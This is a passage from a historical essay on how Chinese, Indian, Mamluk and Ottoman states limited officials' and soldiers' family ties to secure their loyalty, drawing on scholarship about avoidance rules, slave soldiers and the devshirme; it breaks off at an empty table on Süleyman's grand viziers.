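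Magistrates protected themselves by bringing their own people. They hired private secretaries who specialized in law or taxation, paid them out of their own pockets, and took them along to the next post. Personal servants watched the gate and the clerks. Each magistrate thus had a small household staff of the kind Weber called patrimonial, even though the government chose its senior officials by examination.

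Will thinks we need to correct the standard view of the magistrate as helpless and at the mercy of crooked underlings. Practical handbooks were plentiful, and although the number of ranking officials barely grew under the Ming and Qing, the total number of people doing government work increased enormously. The arrangement was also safer for the emperor than it looks, because a corrupt clerk could keep tax money or sell a verdict but had no rank or troops with which to threaten the throne.

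### Land, schools and marriages

While an official was away, his relatives kept the land, collected the rents and dealt with a magistrate who was himself from elsewhere. An official could also give land to his lineage, the group of families descended from one ancestor, so that no single heir could sell it. Fan Zhongyan, a Song statesman, founded the most famous estate of this kind, in Suzhou, around 1050. Its rents supplied his kinsmen with grain and helped pay for their weddings and funerals, and later their examination expenses. Other lineages copied the idea, and some also ran schools. The next generation could then compete for office even if the last official in the family had died poor or in disgrace.

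The Zhangs of Tongcheng used several of these methods. Zhang Tingyu's father, also a high official, wrote an essay urging his descendants to keep their land, and the family intermarried with the Yaos for generations. A magistrate in Tongcheng had to get along with both families, whether or not any of their members held a post nearby.

Yuhua Wang (2022), in *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, describes how postings under the Song also changed whom officials' children married. Families had good reason to marry locally, because a candidate needed prominent local men to vouch for him before he could sit the first examination. But officials spent years in distant provinces, sometimes settled there, and married their children into families there. The policy of keeping officials away from their relatives therefore gave some of them relatives in more places. In a crisis, in-laws close by could be more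 useful than brothers a month's journey away.

### Armies raised at home

The principle broke down in the army after 1850. Regular troops could not stop the Taiping rebels, who overran much of the Yangzi valley. Early in 1853 the emperor ordered Zeng Guofan, a senior official who had gone home to Hunan to mourn his mother, to organize militia there. Zeng built an army instead. He gave commands to friends, students and fellow Hunanese, who chose officers they knew, and those officers recruited men from their home districts. Zeng thought soldiers would fight harder beside neighbors and under a commander they knew. His younger brother Zeng Guoquan led the force that took the rebel capital, Nanjing, in 1864. Zeng's protégé Li Hongzhang raised a similar army in his own home province, Anhui.

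Zeng's army broke almost every part of the avoidance rule, yet it saved the dynasty, which ruled for nearly another half century. Zeng should have worried the court under the loyalty condition set out earlier, since few Qing officials had ever had a better chance of a successful revolt. But he disbanded most of his army after the victory. He already had high rank and honors to lose, and he had spent his life studying a philosophy that taught loyalty to the emperor.

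The court did not regain all its old control. Provincial leaders kept their own armies and the transit taxes that paid for them. Supervision of ordinary officials seems to have slackened too. Under Qing rules, a magistrate was supposed to lose his post if locusts infested his county, because the government took an infestation as proof of neglect. *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates* finds that the state enforced its rules on such disasters before 1880 but not afterward. The new armies may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

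### Relatives near and far

Avoidance rests on the assumption that local ties make officials worse servants of the state. Yuhua Wang tested a version of this assumption using reforms that the Song minister Wang Anshi introduced from 1069, when the dynasty faced enemies in the north and a budget deficit. Surveyors found 34.7 million acres of land that powerful families had hidden from the tax collector. The government also set up a state militia, lent money to farmers in competition with their landlords, and taxed households that had escaped labor service.

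Using court records, Yuhua Wang classified the views of 63 leading politicians. Of these, 34 consistently supported the reforms, 24 consistently opposed them and five were divided. Tomb inscriptions named the families into which their children had married, and usable information on everything the study needed survived for 40 men. Yuhua Wang then measured how closely each man's relatives clustered around him:

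Concentration = sum over all relatives of 1 / (1 + distance in kilometers)

The measure of family concentration adds 1 for each relative in the same town, 0.1 for one who lives 9 kilometers away, and 0.001 for one 999 kilometers away. Men whose families were one standard deviation more concentrated supported the reforms less, by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on average, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

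Yuhua Wang argues that families supported whichever form of protection cost them least. If a man's relatives all lived in one area, the family could pay for a local militia and resented taxes that protected people elsewhere. If they lived all over the country, only a central government could protect them all. The reformer Wang Anshi had relatives scattered across China, while the relatives of Lü Gongzhu, a leading opponent, lived mostly in nearby provinces.

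Forty men are a small basis for a general theory. The formula also responds strongly to relatives in the same town but barely changes whether a cousin lives 100 or 1,000 kilometers away, which is odd for a theory about families that span the country. When Yuhua Wang used an alternative measure based on administrative districts, the result was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant once the calculation included other factors.

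Officials could also want a strong state without being loyal to its ruler. Yuhua Wang argues that politicians with relatives in many regions could organize resistance across those regions, which gave them more bargaining power against the emperor. A ruler could more easily put down a family whose power was concentrated in one place. By moving officials around, emperors may have increased support for central government but made some officials harder to control.

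### Indian officers posted to their home states

Modern India offers a better test of what happens when officials work in their home state, because who does so depends partly on chance. The Indian Administrative Service, an elite corps of a few thousand officers, runs the main government departments and assigns each recruit to one state for life. About a third of the places in each state are reserved for locals, and nearly every recruit asks for their home state. Recruits compete for these places with others from the same state and caste category who joined in the same year. A recruit who happens to have no such rival is about 23 percentage points more likely to get a home posting.

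Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, used this accident to compare otherwise similar officers. They asked 831 senior civil servants, politicians, journalists, business leaders and others to rate officers they knew or knew of, and collected scores for 1,471 officers. On a five-point scale, a home posting lowered an officer's effectiveness rating by 0.28 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. The drop was largest, at 0.48 points, for the ability to resist improper political pressure. A simple comparison of home officers with outsiders would have missed the effect on effectiveness, because recruits with better examination results are more likely to get home postings.

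Home officers did worse than outsiders in states with above-average corruption. In less corrupt states, they did about as well or slightly better. In the corrupt states, they also did worse when more of the officers who joined with them were locals, which suggests Qing officials were right to worry about clusters of men from one place.

Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, reached a more favorable conclusion about local officers. They compared about 300 Indian districts in 1991 and 2001, relying on the fact that states often assign new officers to districts by arbitrary methods such as alphabetical order. When the share of officers from the home state rose by 27 percentage points, the share of villages with a high school rose by 0.6 points, or 4.6 percent. In a typical district this meant about eight extra schools in ten years. Local officers had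 no detectable effect on the number of telephones, which the district administration did not control, so the increase in schools was probably not just a result of faster development overall.

The benefit of local officers appeared only where more people could read and newspapers circulated more widely. Bhavnani and Lee think voters there could find out what officers were doing and press politicians to act. Elsewhere, local officers made no clear difference.

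The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. A school is easy to see and count, and an officer can build one while also doing favors for friends. Bhavnani and Lee's estimate mostly reflects officers near the start of their careers, whereas Xu and colleagues' ratings cover officers with at least eight years of service and show the largest gap among the most senior officers in corrupt states. Both studies find that local officers do better where the public or the law can restrain them.

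Qing magistrates faced no elections, and Bhavnani and Lee note that local officers began to help at a literacy rate of about 20 percent, which was high by nineteenth-century standards. The Indian evidence therefore gives little reason to think that the Qing would have governed better by sending magistrates home. It is less relevant to rebellion, since these officers command no armies, but it shows how a home posting can change whom an official tries to please. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess found in *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018), an earlier version of their study, that home officers were more likely to win promotion late in their careers despite their worse ratings. A new chief minister, the elected head of a state government, favored home officers from his or her own district.

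## Slave soldiers from Baghdad to Cairo, 833 to 1517

Chinese emperors posted officials away from their relatives, but the officials still had families at home who collected rents. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers went further and staffed their armies with young foreigners whom slavery had cut off from their families altogether.

Al-Mu'tasim, the Abbasid caliph from 833 to 842, was the first ruler to depend heavily on slave soldiers. Arab armies had conquered his empire two centuries earlier, but their descendants had settled among the local people and no longer formed an army he could call on. As Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, the Abbasids turned to soldiers with no ties to the old conquerors, including many Turks from Central Asia whom they had bought or captured. In 836 al-Mu'tasim left Baghdad for a new capital at Samarra, farther up the Tigris, and housed the Turks in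 their own quarters. He bought slave women for them to marry and forbade them to marry into local families.

One night in December 861, Turkish officers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in the palace at Samarra. He had already brought down one Turkish general and ordered another's estates confiscated. His eldest son, who feared losing his place in the succession, took the throne with the killers' support but died within six months. By 870 three more caliphs had lost their thrones and then their lives as factions of soldiers fought over who should rule. One of them, al-Mu'tazz, fell because he could not pay his troops.

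The Turks of Samarra had no clans in Iraq to back a revolt, but they could support one another, and they shared a language and the same reasons to fear a caliph who wanted to replace them. Because al-Mu'tasim had housed them together, they were like the servant in the barracks, whose chance of success is high enough to make revolt worthwhile. Command had also begun to pass from father to son less than forty years after al-Mu'tasim came to power. Salih, who led the move against al-Mu'tazz in 869, was the son of the general whose estates al-Mutawakkil had tried to seize, and Salih's main rival was also a general's son.

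Petry thinks isolation made slave soldiers both look down on civilians and fear them. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste that deserved a large share of revenue for protecting the state, but rulers across the Muslim world continued to buy them.

### From purchase to command

The practice reached its fullest form in Egypt and Syria, which former slaves and their descendants ruled as sultans from 1250 to 1517. Merchants supplied Cairo with boys and young men, at first mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea and later mostly Circassians from the Caucasus. The sultan and his senior officers, the amirs, each bought mamluks for their own households.

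The recruits lived in barracks. They converted to Islam, studied the Quran, and then learned archery, fencing, riding and the use of the lance. They had Turkish names and dressed differently from the Egyptians, and many never learned much Arabic.

Koby Yosef, a historian at Bar-Ilan University, built a database of the social ties of sultans and amirs. In *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250-1517)* (Yosef, 2012), he reports that up to the early fourteenth century, many mamluks remained slaves until their master died. Automatic freedom at the end of training, at the age of about twenty or earlier, became the norm only under Barquq, who took the throne in 1382. Historians used to think it was the norm before then too.

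A trained mamluk went on serving his master, who now paid him more and might give him an iqta, the right to collect revenue from a particular piece of land. He did not own the land, and the sultan could take the grant back. Amirs held ranks such as commander of ten or commander of a hundred, and they also had to support their own mamluks from their larger grants. Salar, who helped run the government in the early 1300s, had five hundred mamluks. Every important amir therefore led soldiers whose first loyalty was to him rather than to the sultan.

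Mamluks who had served the same master were expected to support one another. This bond, called khushdashiyya, gave men without brothers something like a family and could outlast the master. Yosef thinks historians have overstated its importance, at least for the period before 1382. Writers of that time distinguished these comrades from real brothers, and a master's mamluks took the place of his family only if he had no sons.

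Mamluks could marry and have children, but their sons could not train in the barracks as they had, because Islamic law forbade enslaving freeborn Muslims. Historians call these sons and later descendants the awlad al-nas, "children of the people", meaning the people who mattered. Many served in the halqa, an auxiliary corps with less training, pay and prestige than the mamluk regiments, which declined further over time. The sultan therefore had to keep buying slaves from merchants to replace his best troops.

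### Ibn Khaldun's praise and Ayalon's model

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun thought this arrangement had saved Islam. In a passage that Petry prints in translation, he writes that the caliphate had sunk into luxury and fallen to the Mongols, and that God then sent the Muslims defenders from among the Turks. He says slavery "hides in itself a divine blessing". In his account, buyers in Egypt paid more for the young men than they were worth because they wanted to make them loyal, not humble them. The recruits arrived with the virtues of nomads, unspoiled by comfort, and the state stayed young because "one intake succeeds another".

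Cyrus had wanted guards who would love nobody more than him, but Ibn Khaldun was more worried about soldiers growing soft. In his theory of history, hardy people from the desert or steppe conquer a rich country, and within a few generations their descendants are too comfortable to defend it. An army that brought in new men from the steppe every generation would escape this decline, even if the men still loved their families. Ibn Khaldun had expressed his admiration for the system years before he moved to Egypt in 1382 and became a senior judge there, so gratitude can't explain it.

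In the twentieth century the historian David Ayalon reduced the system to three principles: a mamluk was loyal to his master, men who had served the same master supported one another, and the mamluks formed a "one-generation nobility", in which sultans and amirs did not leave status, privileges or property to their sons. Many later historians added that only mamluks could hold the highest offices and that mamluks were proud of having been slaves. If the model is right, Egypt came closer than any other large state to separating recruitment from kinship.

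### The seizure of power in 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, belonged to Saladin's family, the Ayyubids. His relatives held Syrian cities and quarreled with him, and ethnic factions divided his army in Cairo. He responded by importing about a thousand Kipchak slaves as a personal guard and housing them beside the Nile. One group took the name Bahris, from the Arabic word for the river.

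Al-Salih died while King Louis IX of France was invading Egypt, and his son Turanshah came from his own base in upper Mesopotamia to claim the throne. The mamluks defeated the French and captured Louis, but Turanshah made clear he would replace his father's officers with men he trusted. The mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250.

These officers had served al-Salih well, but they owed nothing to his son Turanshah, whom they barely knew and who was about to end their careers. Under the loyalty condition set out earlier, he had reduced the value of staying loyal to almost nothing. The officers had also just won a war and had the troops to act against him.

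The mamluks had no new system ready. They first recognized al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, who governed alone for less than three months. They then chose Aybak, a mamluk officer who married her, but made him share the throne with a child from the Ayyubid family. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed, and she died within two weeks. Aybak's followers made his teenage son sultan. Qutuz, one of Aybak's own mamluks, deposed the boy as the Mongols approached, then defeated them at Ayn Jalut in Palestine in September 1260.

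On the way back to Cairo, a group of officers murdered Qutuz. He had refused to make one of them, Baybars, governor of Aleppo, and he seemed to favor men from his own household. The conspirators accepted Baybars as sultan but swore loyalty only after he acknowledged their privileges. In a little over ten years, Egypt's slave soldiers had killed a sultan from the old ruling family and another who had been a slave soldier himself.

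### The old sultan's men and the new sultan's

Turanshah's mistake was hard to avoid. A new sultan inherited his predecessor's best troops, who had been loyal to the dead man. He needed their posts and land revenue for his own mamluks. But as soon as he began to dismiss the old guard, they had good reason to strike first, and khushdashiyya helped them organize. If he left them in place, they could choose the next sultan. Buying more slaves was not a quick solution either, because boys from the steppe needed years of training.

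Barquq survived this stage only in his second reign. Rebel commanders drove him out in 1389, seven years after he took the throne. When he returned in 1390, he replaced many of the powerful commanders in Egypt and Syria with his own men, and he ruled until he died in 1399.

A sultan's son was usually worse off, because most of the soldiers around him belonged to his father's household or to ambitious amirs. *Family Matters* (D'hulster and Van Steenbergen, 2014) examines the successions between 1382 and 1467 and finds that new sultans from outside the family often married into their predecessors' families.

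| Sultan | Son who succeeded him | Sultan's own marriage into an earlier sultan's family |
|---|---|---|
| Barquq (1382–99, with a break) | Faraj, to 1412, with a break | Granddaughter of Sultan Sha'ban |
| Shaykh (1412–21) | Ahmad, 1421 | Barquq's daughter |
| Tatar (1421) | Muhammad, 1421–22 | Shaykh's widow |
| Barsbay (1422–38) | Yusuf, 1438 | Tatar's daughter |
| Jaqmaq (1438–53) | Uthman, 1453 | Barsbay's widow |
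| Inal (1453–61) | Ahmad, 1461 | None |
| Khushqadam (1461–67) | None | Faraj's former slave |

Six of these seven men left the throne to a son, and five of the six sons lost it within a year. Faraj, the sixth, lasted longer but was also deposed.

Historians disagree about whether the fathers wanted to found dynasties. Some, including Amalia Levanoni and Robert Irwin, think everyone understood that the son was a placeholder while the commanders settled who would really rule. Anne Broadbridge believes that the fathers wanted dynasties and failed to get them. In *Sending Home for Mom and Dad* (Broadbridge, 2011), she argues that the father's intention matters more than whether the son kept power. Intention is the right test of whether slavery had stopped these men from wanting heirs, but it doesn't show much about who governed Egypt, which depended on the commanders.

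D'hulster and Van Steenbergen think the marriages gave new sultans a pedigree. A former slave was officially the son of "Abd Allah", a standard name for an unknown father, and a royal wife connected him to a line of rulers. The pattern is clear down to Barsbay but much weaker afterward. Jaqmaq married the widow of his predecessor's father, Inal's only wife came from no sultan's family, and Khushqadam had married Faraj's former slave about twenty years before he became sultan. D'hulster and Van Steenbergen count indirect links for these three, such as the marriage of Inal's son to Jaqmaq's widow. But we would expect to find such links in any small elite whose members married each other.

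### A ruling family, 1279 to 1382

The early sultans did not intend to found a state without heirs. Broadbridge (2024), in *The Dynastic Impulse*, traces their marriages and finds that they sought royal connections almost at once. In 1253 Aqtay, the Bahris' chief commander, married an Ayyubid princess by contract. He then asked to live with her in Cairo's citadel, arguing that her ancestor Saladin had built it. Aybak took this as a bid for the throne and had him murdered.

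Baybars preferred free women from nomadic families that had recently moved to Egypt and Syria, and his wives' male relatives could serve in his army. He had ten children, and in 1264, when he thought a Mongol army was approaching, he had his eldest son paraded through Cairo as his heir. A document read aloud a few days later declared that only Baybars or his son could rule. He later married this son to the daughter of Qalawun, another former Bahri. Qalawun pushed Baybars's family aside, became sultan in 1279, and soon held the same ceremonies for his own son. Broadbridge concludes that these men created the one-generation system by accident, because each wanted a dynasty and could destroy his predecessor's.

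Qalawun's family kept the throne for most of the next century. Mamluk commanders interrupted its rule three times during the youth of Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad, who then reigned without a break from 1310 to 1341. The family's last sultan lost the throne to Barquq in 1382. Historians who follow Ayalon's model tend to treat this century as an exception. Yosef objects that the family ruled longer than the Ayyubids had, and that dynasties were normal in Muslim states. People at the time wrote of the "dynasty of the house of Qalawun" and called the state as a whole the "state of the Turks". The name "state of the mamluks" appeared only after 1382 and remained rare.

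The Qalawunid century is strong evidence against a rule that barred sons from the throne, but weaker evidence that sons held power. Broadbridge notes that only a few Qalawunids governed, and after al-Nasir Muhammad's death commanders installed and removed his descendants much as they liked. In 1346, for example, a revolt that began with the governor of Damascus ended with Egyptian commanders replacing one of al-Nasir Muhammad's sons with another.

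The sons of mamluks below the rank of sultan also did better than the model predicts. According to Yosef, custom gave a mamluk's son a legitimate claim to his father's allowances, iqta, rank and office, strongest for allowances and weakest for office. People often ignored these claims if the son was a minor when his father died. An amir's grant was revocable in principle, but an adult son with friends at court had a fair chance of keeping some of it.

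### Sending for relatives

Some mamluks were reunited with the families from whom slavery had separated them. Salar, the commander with five hundred mamluks, came from Anatolia, where Egyptian forces acquired him after a battle in 1277. By 1299 he was one of two men who controlled the government during al-Nasir Muhammad's youth. He sent messengers to look for his family, who lived under Egypt's enemies, the Mongol rulers of Iran. In 1304, after the Mongol ruler Ghazan died, Salar's mother and two of his brothers slipped across the border with about 200 other Mongol men and their families. Salar, who had not seen them for nearly thirty years, built his mother a house and obtained commands for his brothers.

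When al-Nasir Muhammad tried to break free of Salar a few years later, all three of Salar's known brothers were with the troops outside the citadel, and one of them shot an arrow that struck the frame of the window where the young sultan was sitting. Al-Nasir Muhammad regained control in 1310. He arrested the brothers and let Salar starve to death in prison, and their mother died a few days later. Two of the brothers came out of prison after five years. The fate of the brother who shot the arrow is unknown.

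Relatives thus made Salar stronger while he was in power but also gave the sultan more people to punish. A sultan who let an amir's family into Egypt made a revolt by that amir more likely to succeed, but he also gained hostages he could punish if it failed, which gave the amir a reason not to revolt.

Few mamluks had the chance to bring their families. Yosef (2012), in *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)*, identifies ten amirs who did so before 1382, all Turks or Mongols related by marriage to the house of Qalawun. Most had married into it before they were thirty, when ordinary mamluks rarely had families. They were royal favorites. One, Qawsun, had become a slave only formally, as an adult, and boasted of having skipped the usual training. Yosef therefore treats the arrival of relatives as a privilege of sultans and their in-laws.

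The order of events is less certain than this suggests. Yosef dates the marriage contract between Salar's daughter and a grandson of Qalawun to 1299 and thinks the couple began living together shortly before her relatives came. Broadbridge puts the wedding after the relatives' arrival and thinks they had simply been waiting for Ghazan to die. Yosef can say only that the marriage of another favorite, Yalbugha, took place before 1340 and that his relatives had come by 1338. A sultan's favor might well have brought an amir both a royal wife and permission to send for his parents, without one leading to the other. The conclusion that only a small circle had this chance does not depend on which came first.

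Yalbugha's parents and two brothers joined him in Cairo, and the men of the family received commands. In 1347 he rebelled for a second time and fled north from Damascus with his relatives. He was heading for the lands of a Mongol dynasty in northwestern Iran and the Caucasus, and Broadbridge tentatively suggests that his family had come from that region. If so, he was looking for the kind of refuge that slavery was supposed to take away. His pursuers caught them within days. A governor beheaded him on the road to Cairo, and his father spent three months in prison.

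In about 1380, when Barquq already controlled the government but was not yet sultan, he sent to Circassia for his relatives. The slave merchant who had brought him to Egypt then brought his father, his sisters and several nephews. Barquq rode out of Cairo with the army to meet them and seated his father above himself at a banquet. His father died before Barquq took the throne, but a nephew and a great-nephew grew up in the palace with his sons and later held some of the highest posts in the state, which normally went only to mamluks. The great-nephew died as governor of Syria when the conqueror Timur invaded it in 1401.

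Barquq chose to meet his father where the biblical Joseph had met Jacob, according to a writer close to him. Joseph too had come to Egypt as a slave, risen to power and then found his family again. Yosef shows that writers of the time often compared mamluks with Joseph, usually because of the family reunion rather than the rise from slavery. Yosef found no evidence that mamluks were proud of having been slaves. A freed man who called himself the sultan's mamluk meant that he was a loyal servant. Baybars even tried to pass himself off as a descendant of Genghis Khan. Yosef thinks this evidence fits Patterson's definition of a slave as a person without recognized kin, and that mamluks felt fully free only once they had a family again.

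After 1382 most sultans were former slaves, so more of them had relatives abroad to send for. Yosef finds that only Barquq, Barsbay and Qaytbay (1468–96) brought many relatives and made them amirs. Jaqmaq brought just a sister. Shaykh, Tatar, Inal, Khushqadam and two sultans who reigned briefly in 1467 and 1468 brought nobody. Ayalon, by contrast, described the later part of this period as one of "rule by brothers-in-law and relatives".

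Many relatives also came through the slave trade. Barquq bought Inal and his elder brother together, and he bought Jaqmaq's brother before he bought Jaqmaq. Some recruits therefore had a brother in Cairo from the start, although the system was supposed to bring in men with no family there.

Jo Van Steenbergen has warned that Arabic writers sometimes used the word "brother" for a mamluk's comrade, which complicates all such counts. Broadbridge replies that they usually described comrades as "like brothers". This ambiguity does not affect Salar or Barquq, whose relatives the chroniclers describe arriving from abroad, but it makes it hard to say how many lesser amirs had real brothers with them.

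### What became of the sons

Kollatz (2022), the editor of *Mamluk Descendants*, a collection of studies of mamluks' children and grandchildren, explains that the term awlad al-nas is rare in writings of the period. For a long time it could mean the descendants of any established elite. In the fifteenth century some writers, several of them descendants of mamluks, began to use it specifically for mamluks' descendants. Modern historians applied this narrower meaning to the whole period, which made the descendants look like a separate and excluded class from the beginning.

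Some descendants of mamluks are hard to find in the sources because they did well. Yosef noticed that one late chronicler referred to mamluks' sons who became amirs or scholars simply as amirs or scholars, and kept the term awlad al-nas for those who lived on inherited iqtas, served as ordinary soldiers in the halqa or had various other occupations. A historian who looked only for that term would miss the most successful sons and conclude that there were none.

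Yosef also studied a register of iqtas from about 1376, which lists many descendants of mamluks among the amirs in Cairo. He thinks there were few such men in the early decades because the first mamluks had lived through turbulent years and started families late, if at all. By the middle of the fourteenth century there were enough grown sons to be noticeable, and those with a living father or powerful in-laws had the best chances of becoming amirs. Takao Ito's chapter examines the descendants whom al-Nasir Hasan, a grandson of Qalawun, promoted to amir. Ito interprets these promotions as an attempt to balance different groups rather than a simple preference for mamluks' sons.

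### Weaker families and stronger households after 1382

Ayalon's model fits the fifteenth century much better than the fourteenth. Yosef agrees that after 1382 the immediate family lost importance, dynasties failed to take hold, and ties between masters and mamluks became stronger. Writers even began to use family terms for mamluks. But he does not think these changes happened because people believed that only former slaves were fit to rule.

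He explains it mainly by age and disease. Turkish mamluks who became sultan had usually started families at around 35, while most Circassian sultans had waited until after 45. A Turkish sultan who died at 58 would therefore leave a son of 23, and a Circassian sultan who died at the same age would leave a boy of 13. Repeated outbreaks of plague also killed many of the children. Mamluks without an adult son to succeed them passed their position to the men of their household instead.

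The late start dates from before 1382, when most Circassians in Egypt were war captives from Christian peoples. The Turkish elite despised them and probably freed them later, so the Circassians married later. Cut off from their families and with little hope of royal favor, they came to value their comrades more. They kept these habits when they took power. Yosef adds that Circassians at home had treated their slaves and children in similar ways.

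Age does not explain every case, however. Inal's son Ahmad was a married man when he succeeded his father in 1461, yet he lost the throne within the year. The older account, in which each sultan's household fought the previous sultan's household, explains his fall better. It also explains why Faraj, who became sultan as a boy, was in trouble for much of his reign even though he had adult cousins in high office, one of whom ended up fighting against him. Ayalon's third principle needs the most revision, because mamluks wanted heirs and sometimes managed to promote them. His first two principles describe quite well what usually stopped them from doing so.

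### Endowments for the children

A mamluk who could not leave his iqta to his children could still leave them an income by setting up a waqf. Under Islamic law, this was a permanent endowment of land or buildings whose income supported a mosque, a school or another good cause. The owner could name his descendants as salaried managers or as beneficiaries of part of the income. Because the property belonged to a religious foundation, it was harder for the next sultan to confiscate.

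Daisuke Igarashi's chapter in *Mamluk Descendants* examines what mamluks wrote into these deeds. Their families often had no more than three children, and many founders gave sons and daughters equal shares, although Islamic inheritance rules ordinarily give a daughter half as much as a son. In the fifteenth century, when plague had shrunk many families, founders also provided for their freed slaves and those slaves' children.

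Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, compared two government land surveys, one from the late fourteenth century and one from the late fifteenth. Over that century, the share of farmland that supported soldiers through iqtas fell, while the share in endowments rose. More land also came under arrangements that were partly public and partly private.

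Blaydes blames the ban on passing mamluk status to sons. The ban kept the land collectively held and rewarded military skill, but it also gave each mamluk less reason to care what happened to the state after his death and more reason to amass wealth for his children. Mamluks found that wealth in the land that paid the army.

We cannot infer the founders' motives from the two surveys alone. Piety and fear of confiscation would have led even a childless amir to endow a mosque, and repeated plague disrupted landholding for reasons unrelated to inheritance. Still, the deeds Igarashi studied confirm that providing for relatives was one of the purposes. It became easier for a mamluk's son to live on his father's money during the same hundred years in which he became less able to inherit his father's position.

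Blaydes argues that the loss of revenue left the sultanate open to invasion. The Ottomans conquered it in 1516 and 1517. Many of their own slave soldiers carried firearms, and their sultans had found recruits inside their own borders.

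## The Ottoman levy of boys and the sultan's servants, to about 1600

The mamluk sultans of Cairo bought their recruits from merchants. The Ottoman sultans also used captives, but from the late fourteenth century they took boys from Christian villages they already ruled. For a long time these boys became soldiers, while free Muslim families supplied the chief ministers.

### The fall of Çandarlı Halil

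Early Ottoman viziers were usually scholars who had studied in religious colleges and served as judges. Four of them came from the Çandarlı family, which dominated the office for nearly a century. Many scholars had trained in cities such as Cairo, Damascus or Samarkand, and could have worked for almost any Muslim ruler. The historian Zahit Atçıl recounts that Mehmed II once imprisoned a scholar named Sinan Pasha, but released him after the other scholars threatened to burn their books and leave Ottoman lands forever. The story may be exaggerated, but rival courts probably would have taken them in. These men had a high F in the loyalty condition set out earlier, because they had somewhere to go if they fell out with the sultan.

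Çandarlı Halil was grand vizier, or chief minister, when Mehmed returned to the throne in 1451. Halil wanted peace with the Byzantines, since an attack on Constantinople might provoke another crusade. Mehmed wanted the city and thought Halil had controlled his father. But the janissaries respected Halil, so Mehmed kept him on at first and surrounded him with viziers who favored a siege. After taking Constantinople in 1453, Mehmed had enough prestige to remove Halil. He imprisoned and executed him, and confiscated the family's property. Ottoman chroniclers say an earlier Çandarlı vizier helped start the slave army by suggesting that the sultan claim a fifth of the captives his raiders took.

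Historians have usually dated government by the sultan's slaves from Halil's death. Atçıl argues that it began seventy years later, and names seventeen grand viziers who held office after Halil and before 1523. Four were scholars, and three fit none of Atçıl's main categories. Atçıl classes the other ten as sons of Byzantine and Balkan nobles, though the origins of two are uncertain and another was the son of an agha, or officer, from near Bursa. Mesih Pasha, one of the clearer cases, was a nephew of the last Byzantine emperor.

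These nobles had converted to Islam, and many had grown up in the palace, but they still had useful relatives. Mahmud Pasha, Mehmed's best-known grand vizier, had a brother at the Serbian court who helped keep the peace between the two states. The Çandarlıs also recovered, and Halil's youngest son became a judge and then, in 1498, grand vizier under Mehmed's successor.

### From village to barracks

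The levy, or devshirme, was hard to reconcile with Islamic law, which protected Christian subjects from enslavement and forced conversion. Unusually full records survive from the levy of 1603–4.

In October 1603 a janissary officer arrived in Bursa, in northwestern Anatolia, and registered his decree with the local judge. It ordered fathers to bring the officer their sons aged fifteen to twenty. The general rules called for one boy from every forty households. Officers looked for healthy, unmarried village boys who had not learned a trade. The rules excluded boys who had already been to Istanbul and orphans, who were supposedly greedy and badly brought up. They also advised against choosing tall boys, who were supposed to be foolish, or short ones, who were supposed to be troublemakers.

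Clerks recorded each boy's parents, age, scars and eye color, along with his old name and his new Muslim one. They kept two copies so that nobody could easily swap one boy for another on the road. The boys traveled in groups of 100 to 150, wearing red clothes and pointed hats that their families had to pay for. Their guards had orders never to camp twice in the same place or accept food from villagers.

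In Istanbul, Christian families housed the boys for two or three days. The commander of the janissaries then inspected them naked for physical defects, and they were probably circumcised around this time. The most promising went to the palace school. Most of the rest went to work for Turkish farmers, usually for three to eight years, and learned the language and Muslim customs. Boys from the Balkans went to Anatolia and boys from Anatolia to the Balkans, which made it harder to run home. If a boy died on a farm, the farmer had to report the death in court and prove its cause. After their farm work, the boys worked as laborers in Istanbul for several more years before joining the janissaries.

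### Hidden sons and eager recruits

The 1603–4 register lists 2,604 recruits. Their average age was about sixteen and a half, three years higher than a century before, and 41 percent were 18 or over. Older boys may have coped better with the journey and the hard labor. They also still had time to learn to use firearms, which took less training than older weapons. But recruits of that age would still remember their parents and their first language.

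Some recruits were already Muslim. The groups from Bosnia contained 410 Muslims, nearly a sixth of the whole levy, and 82 Christians. Bosnia was the one region where the sultans levied Muslims, under a special permission from Mehmed II, and the rules assigned these boys to the palace gardens.

The officers spent about five months around Bursa and a year in Bosnia, which gave people time to bargain. The Bursa decree threatened to execute anyone who hid a boy, so hiding must have been common. Some villagers falsified baptism records, circumcised boys or claimed that the boys were married. Judges and other local officials lobbied for families. The villagers of Eğerciler got their boys back by explaining that they supplied the capital with sheep and needed shepherds. In 1564, parents from Sis, in southern Anatolia, traveled to Istanbul and kidnapped their sons.

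Other families saw the levy as a way out of poverty, and some young men tried to sneak into the groups of recruits. The Bursa officer had orders to accept only those who met the criteria. Clerks marked a few recruits from Bosnia and Albania as possibly Jewish, and the janissaries did not admit Jews. Officials could send a whole group to work in the naval arsenal because of such a suspicion.

A man could succeed in the sultan's service and still keep his old attachments. Georges of Michelis, a Greek levied in the 1560s, told the Inquisition in Sicily that he had risen to command the palace gardeners, who policed Istanbul. He had retired at 48 and sailed to Messina to declare himself a Christian. He had good reason to exaggerate his faith before that court, but he had gone there voluntarily.

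### The palace school and Süleyman's viziers

Boys at the palace school lived under strict discipline, supervised by white eunuchs. They studied Islam, Turkish, Arabic and Persian, and practiced archery, wrestling and riding. The better pupils moved on to serve in the palace cellar, then the treasury, and finally the privy chamber, where the sultan slept. Those who missed a promotion joined the cavalry. Until they graduated, pupils were not supposed to leave the inner palace or have contact with the outside world, though the historian Mustafa Âlî complained that some pretended to be ill to get out to the hospital.

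In 1523 Sultan Süleyman promoted his friend Ibrahim straight from the privy chamber to grand vizier, ahead of more senior men. Atçıl dates the rule of true palace servants from this appointment. The table is based on Atçıl's account of the eight grand viziers Süleyman appointed.

| Grand vizier | In office | Entry into service | End of his time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
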